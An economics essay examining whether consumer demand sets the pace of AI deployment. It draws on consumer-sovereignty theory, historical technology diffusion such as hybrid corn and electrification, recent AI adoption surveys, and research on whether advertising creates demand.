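# Can consumer demand govern the speed of AI deployment?

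## The claim that buyers set the pace of AI

Consumer sovereignty is the doctrine that consumers' choices determine what an economy produces. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it implies that companies can spread AI only as fast as people want it, since a product that nobody wants earns its maker nothing. On this view, the public already governs the pace of AI through what it buys and doesn't buy, even if critics find that pace alarming.

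The claim that buyers set the pace of AI is hard to test because it combines several statements about markets. Some of these may hold for a chatbot subscription but not for an AI system in a call centre.

### Consumer sovereignty and dollar voting

Adam Smith called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production" in 1776, but the idea of consumers' sovereignty got its name only in the 1930s, from the economist William Harold Hutt. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* quotes the definition from Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. Hutt wrote that a consumer is sovereign when "in his role of citizen" he has not handed over to political institutions the power that he can exercise through "his power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". The power to refrain matters a great deal for AI, since buyers can slow a technology only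 by not buying it.

An early reviewer in *The Economic Journal* admitted that he could not understand the term, and the economist Jacob Viner thought "individual" sovereignty would have served Hutt better. Hutt meant the term as an ideal for judging economic systems. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare or market efficiency and cared mainly about who should hold power in a free society.

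The doctrine rests on an analogy between buying and voting. Mid-twentieth-century textbooks called it "dollar voting", meaning that each purchase is a vote for making more of a product, and a product that sells badly loses the resources that went into it. The analogy understates how well markets can serve minorities that would lose an election. As an essay from the Mises Institute points out, shoemakers mass-produce the standard sizes rather than polling the public and making every shoe to fit the median foot, and niche sellers serve people with very large or very small feet.

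That advantage does not carry over well to speed, because two neighbours can wear different sizes but cannot live in two societies, one adopting AI quickly and the other slowly. Buyers also have unequal influence. If spending counts as voting, someone who spends $200 a month on AI has ten times as many votes as someone who spends $20, and a person who objects to AI altogether has no votes and can only decline to buy.

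### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is a current version of the doctrine. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, praises "market discipline", under which the seller "learns and changes when the buyer fails to show, or exits the market". In his account, an exchange happens only if it benefits both sides. If AI companies are subject to this discipline, one that pressed its products on reluctant customers would soon have to stop.

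In the manifesto, Andreessen endorses accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development, rather than whatever pace the public prefers. He calls preventable deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder". He also treats human wants as infinite. If they are, buyers will always want something more, and market discipline can steer suppliers from one product to another without ever slowing them all down.

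Technology executives tend to cite demand when they explain why they built a particular product. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that developers testing OpenAI's early models kept trying to chat with them, and he cited this "clear demand from users" among the reasons for building ChatGPT. He also said that many people at the company expected it to flop. OpenAI knew that developers wanted to chat with its models, but it learned how widely the public shared that interest only by releasing ChatGPT.

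Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that almost a billion people were using Meta AI each month. He also argued for AI companions on the grounds of loneliness, saying that the average American has fewer than three friends, while the average person "has demand for meaningfully more", something like fifteen (FlowingData, 2025). Justin McLeod, then the chief executive of the dating app Hinge, disagreed and likened AI friendship to fatty food (Fortune, 2025). The two men can agree that people want friends, but they dispute whether this counts as demand for AI. Zuckerberg's figure does not settle the dispute, because it counts users without measuring what they would pay for the product or what they would choose in its place.

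Altman has also appealed to wants that people do not have yet. At a conference in October 2023, he predicted that in ten years "people are going to say, 'How can we say we didn't want this?'" (Jones, 2023, *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*). His argument relies on people approving afterward, which differs from buyers setting the pace during deployment.

The claim that adoption sets the pace of AI does not imply that consumers do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. O'Reilly summarises their position as saying that the pace depends on adoption, not innovation. But they trace slow adoption to many causes besides what people want. Workers need time to change their habits, firms have to reorganise, and regulators hold back risky uses in fields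 such as medicine. Electric power didn't show up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. Consumers' tastes had little to do with that delay.

The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, takes the opposite view. Kate Brennan, its senior director, says that many consumers use AI mainly because they cannot avoid it, rather than because they want to chat with a bot. She says AI firms have spent enormous sums on equipment and are therefore making a "deliberate push for AI everywhere — no matter whether the demand is there". Her examples are the AI answer at the top of a Google search and the AI agent on a company's helpline, with its soothing voice and fake typing sounds.

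A quick look at company accounts does not settle the matter. When Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported their earnings in October 2026, Chittum (2026) wrote in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that "AI demand is hot, and spending on it is monstrous." A believer in consumer sovereignty will say that the demand caused the spending, while Brennan would say that the spending explains why companies are pushing AI. Both would expect demand and spending to rise together.

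### What spreads, and who chooses it

Part of the disagreement comes from people using distinct terms interchangeably. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which is turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

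Release is a developer's decision to make an AI model or product available. Deployment means putting AI to work in products, workplaces and public services, whether or not the people affected chose it. For example, deployment affects a client whose contract goes through the law firm's new tool, even though she hasn't adopted anything and may not know the tool exists. People who say that AI is moving fast may mean release, adoption or deployment. The claim that buyers set the pace is about deployment. It holds that deployment goes only as fast as adoption, and adoption only as fast as demand.

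Adoption also looks faster or slower depending on whether one counts users or hours of use. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Most used it rarely, and their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Consumers, meaning people who buy or use a product for private purposes, are not the only ones who choose AI products. Firms and governments also buy AI for their own purposes, and the people who then use it are often employees who had no say in the decision.

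People can use AI without having chosen to buy it. Suppose a woman rings her electricity supplier about a wrong bill, and an AI agent answers. A developer released the underlying model, a software company built the agent, and the electricity supplier bought it, perhaps to save on staff. The caller pays for electricity and never decided to buy AI, though a survey might well count her as an AI user. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes similar complaints about chatbots that pose as human agents and firms that cut costs by removing the option of speaking to a person.

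The caller can switch to another electricity supplier, and if enough callers do, her old supplier may drop the agent and the developer may lose a sale. But she would have to change her whole electricity contract to object to one phone call, and she would gain nothing if the new supplier's helpline works the same way.

Economists knew the pattern long before AI. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an older encyclopedia entry, describes a television viewer who has some influence over programmes, but less than he thinks. He believes he votes for programmes by watching them, but the sponsor pays for them and responds to sales of its own product. His viewing matters only so far as the sponsor believes that viewers go on to buy that product.

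### Two senses of "govern"

The claim that consumers govern the speed of AI can mean two things. The first is control, meaning that a change in consumer demand substantially changes the speed. The second is answerability, meaning that the speed matches what people want after considering how AI helps and harms them.

Consumers control the speed of AI deployment to the extent that a change in their demand would change it. Suppose they wanted AI a fifth less than they do. They have a great deal of control if deployment would then be almost a fifth slower, but hardly any if it would be only one per cent slower. Without such a comparison, the claim that buyers set the pace is empty. According to the essay from the Mises Institute, Hutt and other defenders of consumer sovereignty waver between a tautology and a normative standard. That criticism also applies to AI, because somebody paid for every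 AI product ever sold, so "buyers chose this" would be true at any speed.

Answerability is the normative side. The encyclopedia entry similarly distinguishes a descriptive form of the doctrine, in which production responds to consumers' wants, from a normative form, in which an economy is judged by how well it satisfies those wants.

Control and answerability can exist without each other. Sellers of an addictive drug may respond to every change in demand while many of their customers wish they could stop, which is control without answerability. The entry describes the reverse case, in which a central authority could learn people's preferences through questionnaires or votes and direct resources to match. Consumers would then get what they wanted without their purchases having any effect. Polls in which people say AI is moving too fast are therefore evidence about answerability, but they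 don't settle whether consumers have control.

### The argument in six premises

The same entry breaks the usual case for consumer sovereignty into steps. Each consumer knows his own wants best and expresses them through his choices in the market. Profit and competition make production follow those choices. A government therefore gives consumers the most power by leaving competitive markets alone. The entry calls this a misleading version of the doctrine because it confuses satisfying wants with freedom of choice, a separate principle. As a claim about the speed of AI, the argument needs more steps, which six premises set out.

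1. Adoption speed follows buyers' willingness to pay. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for a product. When it rises, adoption should quicken, and when it falls, adoption should slow.

2. Buyers' wants are their own. Sellers find wants that already exist and serve them, a description of consumer markets that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith rejected.

3. Use reflects a decision to buy. The AI answer above a list of search results is an awkward case, since the person typed a query and may not have asked for AI at all.

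4. Refusing or leaving is cheap. The price of leaving includes the time, the data and the contacts that a person gives up along with the product.

5. Consumers are the buyers who matter, directly or through the firms that serve them. The woman on the helpline comes under the second half of this premise. Her wishes count if her electricity supplier has to heed them.

6. Suppliers slow down when demand weakens. This is Andreessen's market discipline, and not every friend of free markets grants that it binds. Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, objected that a producer depends on consumers only by his own choice, one that "he is free to revoke at any time". Producers pursue money other things being equal, and a developer with patient investors or a mission may find that other things are not equal. By Altman's account to Stratechery, OpenAI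 began as a research laboratory without a product, revenue or any idea of a business model.

Consumers control the pace of AI deployment only if every premise except the second holds. For a loss of enthusiasm among consumers to slow deployment, they must be able to act on it by using AI less (premises 3 and 4), their lower willingness to pay must slow adoption (premise 1), their purchases must make up a large part of the market or their preferences must reach it through the firms that buy AI (premise 5), and developers must respond (premise 6). If several premises hold only partly, the losses multiply. For example, if half of a change is lost at each of three steps, only an eighth remains, so a 20 per cent fall in how much AI consumers want slows deployment by 2.5 per cent.

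The second premise bears on who directs consumer demand. If advertising created all the demand for AI, a fall in demand would still slow deployment, provided that the other premises held, but sellers would be directing what consumers bought.

A central authority could make the speed of AI deployment answerable to people by asking them what they wanted, without relying on these premises. Consumers' purchases can do so only if all six premises hold, and even that is not enough. Purchases weigh people by what they can spend and leave out anyone who is affected by AI without buying it, such as a worker whose employer replaces her. Adding up gains to some people and losses to others requires a further rule, which consumer sovereignty does not provide, according to the encyclopedia entry. A buyer's want can also be her own without being well considered. The entry includes cases where people choose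 without knowing what a product will do or have conflicting wants. For example, a person may willingly pay for an AI companion and regret the habit by the end of the year.

A consumer can choose whether to buy a chatbot, but not how fast society adopts AI. Her purchase reflects her opinion of the product given the rate at which everyone else is buying, and her opinion of that rate may be quite different.

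## How demand enters the speed at which a technology spreads

The best evidence for the first premise, that adoption speeds up when buyers will pay more, comes from American farms of the 1930s and 1940s. Hybrid corn seed, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than the open-pollinated seed it replaced. Iowa's farmers switched almost completely within about four years, while Alabama's started twelve years later and took twice as long. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches traced much of the difference in speed to how much money farmers in each place stood to make. This is still the standard case, and according to Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, every economist knows it and every graduate programme teaches it.

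### Hybrid corn

Griliches had yearly figures for the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states and in 132 smaller districts within them. To each series he fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which growth is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of acreage under hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling at which that share levels off, b is the growth rate, and a slides the whole curve earlier or later. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, a straight line with slope b. The left-hand side equals ln(1/9) when a region has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling and ln 9 when it has reached 90 per cent. The distance between them is ln 81, or about 4.4, so the passage from 10 to 90 per cent takes ln 81 / b years. Griliches's estimates for five of the states give these times:

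| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Growth rate b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (% of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80 |

To explain the growth rates, Griliches looked at how much a farmer gained per acre and how many acres of corn the average farm had. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest where yields were already high. A 20 per cent increase adds ten bushels to an acre that yields fifty but only four to one that yields twenty. These measures of profitability accounted for 57 to 69 per cent of the variation in speed, depending on the data and the form of the equation he used.

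His results also give a rough estimate of how strongly the speed of adoption responds to what buyers stand to gain. Economists express such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. The elasticity of adoption speed with respect to a region's earlier yields was 0.57 across the districts and 0.66 across the states. On those figures, a gain one-fifth smaller would have slowed the spread of hybrids by 12 to 14 per cent. Profit clearly mattered, but at this first step the percentage change in speed was about a third smaller than the percentage change in gain.

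That estimate compares places with each other, but Griliches also looked at changes over time. He tried to explain each year's increase in hybrid acreage by the price of corn, the price of seed and how well hybrids had done the year before. The upward trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing further. With tractors, he noted, only the worst years of the Depression, 1932 to 1934, visibly disturbed the curve. He thought the returns on hybrid seed were so large that they outweighed everything else. In Kansas, farmers got back 300 to 1,000 per cent of the extra cost. If a product is that good a bargain, buyers can come to want it somewhat less and still buy it, which suggests that they have the least control over how fast the most useful technologies spread.

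The study has some weaknesses, most of which Griliches raised himself. The officials who compiled the acreage figures worked under instructions that amounted to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." This would make any growth curve seem to fit better, although he read their correspondence and judged the effect small. Three official measures of how far hybrids outyielded the old seed were unrelated to one another. Farmers on good corn land also tended to be prosperous, so income or schooling might explain some of what he attributed to profit. But he pointed out that farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt, who weren't poor but whose corn did badly, still switched slowly. He had no data on advertising by seed companies.

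Profit to the farmer also explains only part of Alabama's delay. Alabama reached 90 per cent of its ceiling about sixteen and a half years after Iowa, and twelve of those years passed before it reached even 10 per cent. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay, because good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing season and each set of pests. Seed companies went first to the places with the densest corn acreage, where they expected to sell the most, so demand had some influence on the starting dates, but only through the companies' forecasts. Public research stations brought the dates forward in some states, and in others the authorities used police powers to exclude outside seed companies.

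Corn farmers similarly had no use for a tractor at any price until more versatile designs arrived by the 1930s, because early models could not drive between rows of growing corn without destroying the crop.

The buyers in Griliches's study were also businesses. They could compare two fields at harvest and measure the difference, yet almost none planted all their corn with hybrids the first time they tried them. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a chatbot has a much vaguer idea of what it is worth. The evidence from hybrid corn therefore supports the first premise for firms that can measure their gains, but leaves open how well the premise holds for consumers.

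### Slow diffusion and weak demand

An S-shaped curve is poor evidence of why people adopt a technology. The economist Edwin Mansfield derived the same logistic shape from contagion, by assuming that a non-user's chance of switching rises with the number of users nearby. Griliches used the curve to summarise his data. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a formula in which adoption simply advances with time, and in an appendix to his thesis he had tried one in which the rate depended directly on profit.

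Marketing researchers often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969, which separates people who adopt on their own account from people who follow others:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the rate at which that share grows. The share who have not yet adopted is 1 − F. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which they adopt regardless of how many others have. The coefficient of imitation, q, raises that rate in proportion to F. If p is zero, the equation produces a logistic curve with growth rate q.

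Reviewing 213 sets of published estimates in 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, measured per year. New adoptions peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), which with these values is about 6.2 years after launch. Halving q to 0.19 delays the peak to about 8.4 years. It stretches the later stages even more, because the time until 90 per cent of eventual adopters have the product goes from 11.8 years to 19.1. (Some products need a critical mass of users before they spread at all, which this equation leaves out.)

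The equation does not include the ceiling, which is the number of people who will ever adopt. Multiplying F by the ceiling gives the number of adopters. If the ceiling is a fifth lower, each year brings a fifth fewer new users, but the peak still comes after 6.2 years. Weak demand, in the sense of a low ceiling, is therefore different from slow diffusion.

Low eventual demand and slow adoption can look the same in the early years. Ashby and Benton are hypothetical towns of 100 people, both with p at 0.03. Everyone in Ashby will eventually adopt a product, but q is only 0.19. In Benton q is 0.38, but only 75 people will ever want the product. After three years each town has 11 users, so the count doesn't show whether the other residents dislike the product or are taking their time. After ten years Benton has 61 users and Ashby has 52. After twenty, Ashby has 92 and Benton has stopped at 75.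 ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so low use of AI in some trade or age group may still reflect either low demand or slow adoption.

The model also does not include price. Researchers estimate p and q from past sales, so both numbers reflect willingness to pay along with awareness, advertising, shortages and anything else that affected those sales. A good fit is therefore consistent with the first premise but does not confirm it. Griliches's work is stronger evidence because he also asked why the growth rate differed from place to place.

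### Electric motors and the need to rebuild

A farmer could sow hybrid seed with the planter he already owned. The first hybrid kernels had been the wrong size for ordinary planters, a problem breeders struggled with until Donald Jones found a way around it in 1918. Buyers usually have to do more to adopt general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which keep improving.

Electricity is the best-known example. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why American factories took so long to electrify. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories around 1900 and reached about half only around 1920. The decision to buy lay with the factory owner, who usually had a working steam engine in a building designed around it, with shafts and belts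 carrying power to every floor. Replacing the engine with one large motor saved him little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor, which allowed lighter, single-storey buildings laid out to suit the flow of work, but he needed a new factory to get them.

Consumers indirectly sped up the electrification of factories through what they bought, even though they had no opinion about electric motors. Industries with fast-growing sales, such as tobacco and transport equipment, were building new plants anyway, so they electrified early.

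If almost any obstacle counts as low willingness to pay, the first premise can hardly fail. It would hold even in this case, because the owner of a sound steam-driven factory wasn't willing to pay much for electric motors. It is easy to stretch economic explanations in this way. In the conclusion to his study, Griliches wrote that with a little ingenuity he could redefine 90 per cent of the "sociological" variables, among which he counted education and social standing, as economic ones. The claim that buyers set the pace therefore has to separate buyers who don't want a technology from those who can't use it yet because of a building, a law or a missing part. Slow adoption is evidence of what people want only when they hold back for the first reason.

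David was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms that bought computers, like those that had adopted the dynamo, still had to reorganise their work around them.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg offered a more general account in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). In their model, a technology such as the semiconductor is worth little until firms in other industries invent products and methods that use it. Those firms are the decisive buyers. They invest more if they expect better chips, and chip makers improve their chips faster if they expect more uses. Because neither side receives all the benefit its work brings to the other, both innovate too little and too late. Consumers may badly want the final products but have no way to coordinate the two sides.

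In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Who made the decision to buy depended on the technology. Shipping lines bought steamships, hospitals bought scanners, and households took up telephones, though only after someone had built an exchange. In a 2004 study of industrial countries, Comin and Hobijn linked faster adoption to schooling, openness to trade, the type of government and how widely a country had adopted the preceding technology. A household's desire for a telephone has little effect on any of these. As in Alabama, much of the delay came before the technology was available to most people.

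### Organisations as the limit on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this history to AI. They argue that each stage between a new method and its effects has its own speed limit, so people being slow to change is only one cause of delay. In his slides for a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists slow-changing habits, firms and rules, but also a limit on product development, which is the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. He notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

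A 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are seldom the parts that delay the rest. Earlier technology has already captured the easy savings, and what remains often depends on a regulator or on several parties agreeing to change at once. According to the guide, developers are adjusting to this. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tailored advice about spraying pesticide. This suggests that OpenAI does not expect demand alone to get farmers using its models.

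In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their latest statement of the view, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept more about AI's power than before. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat that as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs, and they criticise people who would rather keep institutions as they are. Their list of what slows AI down includes regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback, but not refusal by consumers. If they are right, the public has some influence over the speed of AI, but mostly through politics and the workplace.

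Surveys of workers lend the argument some support. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared the jobs in which people use generative AI with the jobs that earlier researchers expected it to affect. The predictions explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on which researchers made them. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than predicted, and the paper suggests that compliance and data privacy rules, along with modest technical skills, may be holding them back. People use AI more than predicted in jobs that give them a lot of freedom to decide how they work. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in adoption between the United States and Europe are closely associated with how firms manage their staff and whether they actively encourage AI. These are correlations,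 and workers who are keen on AI may also persuade their employers to encourage it. But the findings are consistent with employees wanting AI and managers deciding whether they may use it.

### How fast AI has spread

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares it with a century of household technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American homes, and the telephone took about six. Adoption times have shortened steadily, and by extending the trend Epoch AI calculated that a product launched in 2022 should take about eight years to reach 10 per cent of Americans. Just under two years after ChatGPT's launch, 10 per cent of Americans were using it weekly, and about six months later 30 per cent were.

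Some of that speed has little to do with how much people want AI. A household that wanted electricity in 1910 had to be near a power line and pay for wiring, whereas a chatbot runs on a phone or computer that its user already has. ChatGPT is also free for most people. According to Epoch AI's figures, the share of ChatGPT's users who paid for it fell from about 5.5 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in April 2025, while the total number of users rose from 110 million to 500 million. Most of that growth therefore came from people who paid nothing. They might have been willing to pay twenty dollars a month or only twenty cents, so their fast adoption of a free product is weak evidence of what people will pay.

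Narayanan and Kapoor reply differently in their guide, arguing that access to a product is not the same as diffusion. They object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix, because those services had reasons to grow slowly at first. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to gain its next 100 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than one per cent of users used them on a given day.

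A quarterly survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 gives some support to both sides. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, people took up generative AI faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but about as fast as the personal computer at work. The gap between private and work use then widened. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, use outside work rose from 36.0 to 48.7 per cent in the year to August 2025, while use for work rose only from 33.3 to 37.4 per cent. We would expect this if organisations slow adoption, although many jobs also offer little for a chatbot to do.

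The share of people who use AI at all is the most quoted figure, and the least informative about how far AI has entered their work. By August 2025 it stood at 54.6 per cent, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, reported, ten points up on the year. The team's later figures, in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, track intensity as well:

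| American workers aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Nearly two in five workers now use AI in a given week, but it assists in only about one working hour in sixteen. Assisted hours grew by just over half between 2024 and 2026, mostly because more workers began using AI. Dividing those hours by the number of weekly users suggests that the average user's assisted hours rose by only about a tenth.

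Other surveys show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports on a Gallup poll of nearly 24,000 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI in their work and 13 per cent used it daily. Among Americans familiar with AI tools, Ipsos found that the share who use them often or sometimes had barely changed since November 2025, while the share who use them often had risen from 17 to 24 per cent.

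Estimates of how many people use AI depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the share who ever used one as of February 2026. Edison Research put weekly use of AI platforms at 52 per cent that same month and 65 per cent in May, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). Weekly users can't outnumber people who ever use AI, so the two surveys must be counting somewhat different things. Edison Research interviewed only about 1,000 people each time, and a 13-point rise in three months would need confirming before anyone relied on it.

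Differences between people in the same line of work are harder to attribute to question wording. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20 per cent of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 per cent do in only one occupation in six. When the researchers listed the main tasks of each person's job and asked which ones AI helped with, the share did not exceed 70 per cent for any task. People who do nearly identical work and have the same products available often differ in whether they use AI.

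Bick and colleagues think experience explains part of the difference. People who use AI for one task tend to go on to use it for others, as if they had to make the effort of learning it only once. Iowa's farmers, too, began with a small part of their land. If learning works this way, people will use AI for more of their work over some years even without new enthusiasm, and an employer who forbids the first experiment may prevent many later ones.

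## Whether sellers create the demand they serve

The second premise, that buyers' wants are their own, is less certain for consumers than it was for farmers. Corn farmers could check a seed company's claims at harvest, but someone deciding whether she wants an AI companion has no such test, and the seller may have given her the idea. If the premise fails, sellers could speed up AI deployment by spending more on advertising, and the fact that people buy AI would do little to justify the pace.

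### Galbraith and Hayek on learned wants

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, wrote that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He was attacking economists who defended ever-higher production on the grounds that people want the goods. He argued that this defence works only if the wants are urgent, and that a want can't be urgent unless it originates with the person who has it. In a rich society, he thought, more and more wants arise from the process of satisfying them. People want what their neighbours have bought, and producers advertise to make people want what they sell.

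Galbraith imagined a man whom demons seize each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. We should applaud his efforts to find the goods, unless he had raised the demons himself, in which case he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith called the dependence of wants on production the "dependence effect". He concluded only that economists could no longer assume people were better off at a higher level of production.

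The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He granted that people learn nearly all their wants, apart from food, shelter and sex, by seeing what others enjoy, but he denied that this makes them unimportant. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had written novels, and that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek also accused Galbraith of wrongly inferring that producers determine wants from the claim that wants depend on what is produced. Every producer tries to shape what people want, but the result also depends on rival producers and on the example of other consumers, which Hayek thought much more powerful. He admitted that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what people wanted.

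The first objection refutes Galbraith's conclusion but not his observation. Hardly anyone wanted a chatbot in 2021, so sellers of AI were not simply serving an existing want. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* quotes a 1998 interview in which Jobs said of his own customers that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them. The second premise therefore has to be weakened to the claim that people may learn a want from what is on offer but then judge the offer for themselves.

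Hayek's second objection relies on competition between sellers, which does less to stop them from creating demand for a whole category of product. When OpenAI advertises ChatGPT and Google advertises Gemini, neither can dictate which one people prefer, but both are telling the public that AI is worth having. Their effects on each other's market share may cancel out while their effects on demand for AI add up. Hayek answered that producers' combined efforts are still only one influence among many, but the size of that influence has to be measured.

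### Why people respond to advertisements

If consumers had fixed tastes and already knew every product and price, advertising would not affect them. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003) sorts economists' explanations of why it does into three groups, each with different implications for consumer sovereignty.

On the informative account, advertisements tell people that a product exists, what it does and what it costs. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even an advertisement without facts can be informative, because sellers of good products gain most when customers remember the name and come back. Advertising then helps consumers govern the market by showing them how to satisfy wants they already have. For example, someone who has always struggled with official letters learns that a chatbot can draft them and buys a subscription.

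On the persuasive account, advertising changes people's tastes. In 1928, the economist Dorothea Braithwaite proposed judging a purchase by what the buyer wanted before seeing the advertisement. By that standard, persuasion leads people to buy the wrong quantities at prices that include the cost of persuading them, and it can leave them better off only if the price falls. If this account is right, sales figures partly reflect sellers' efforts, and treating them as votes for faster AI deployment would count some demand that sellers created.

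George Stigler and Gary Becker offered the complementary account in 1977. In it, tastes stay the same, but the advertisement adds something to the product, such as prestige. A well-advertised watch impresses more people, so its buyer gets more for her money. This account keeps consumers sovereign, but perhaps too easily, because nobody can observe how much prestige a buyer enjoys, and so an economist could explain almost any response to advertising this way. For example, a man who subscribes to a chatbot because advertisements made him feel out of date would count as having bought the pleasure of feeling modern.

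Daniel Ackerberg studied advertising for a new yogurt, Yoplait 150, to separate information from persuasion. People who had already eaten the yogurt knew that it existed and how it tasted, so purely informative advertising should have affected only people who had never tried it, while persuasive advertising should have affected both groups. Ackerberg found that the advertisements mainly affected people who had never bought the yogurt. This supports the second premise, though people can judge a yogurt after eating it once and may need months to judge an AI companion. According to Bagwell, the evidence strongly suggests that no single account of advertising holds in all markets.

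### How much advertising sells

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman matched television advertising for 288 American consumer brands with weekly sales in 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014. Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of advertising. To avoid this, the researchers used chance variation in when and where advertisements ran. Advertisers book as much as 80 per cent of television time well in advance, often in bulk, and make do with whatever slots remain, so the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs is partly a matter of luck. The researchers compared each store with itself over time, after allowing for the season and for national trends. As a check, they looked at counties on either side of the border between two television markets, where neighbours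 see different amounts of advertising, and got almost the same answer.

The median brand had an advertising elasticity of 0.014, so permanently doubling its advertising would raise its sales by about 1 per cent. Even for a brand at the 90th percentile, with an elasticity of 0.092, the increase would be less than 7 per cent. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sales responded far more to price. At the median price elasticity of about −1.6, a price cut of 0.6 per cent would raise sales as much as doubling the advertising.

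If a manufacturer's margin is 30 per cent of the retail price, more than 80 per cent of these brands also lost money on their advertising in a given week. The median brand recovered only 12 cents of each dollar it spent that week. About a third of brands made more money than they would have if they had not advertised at all.

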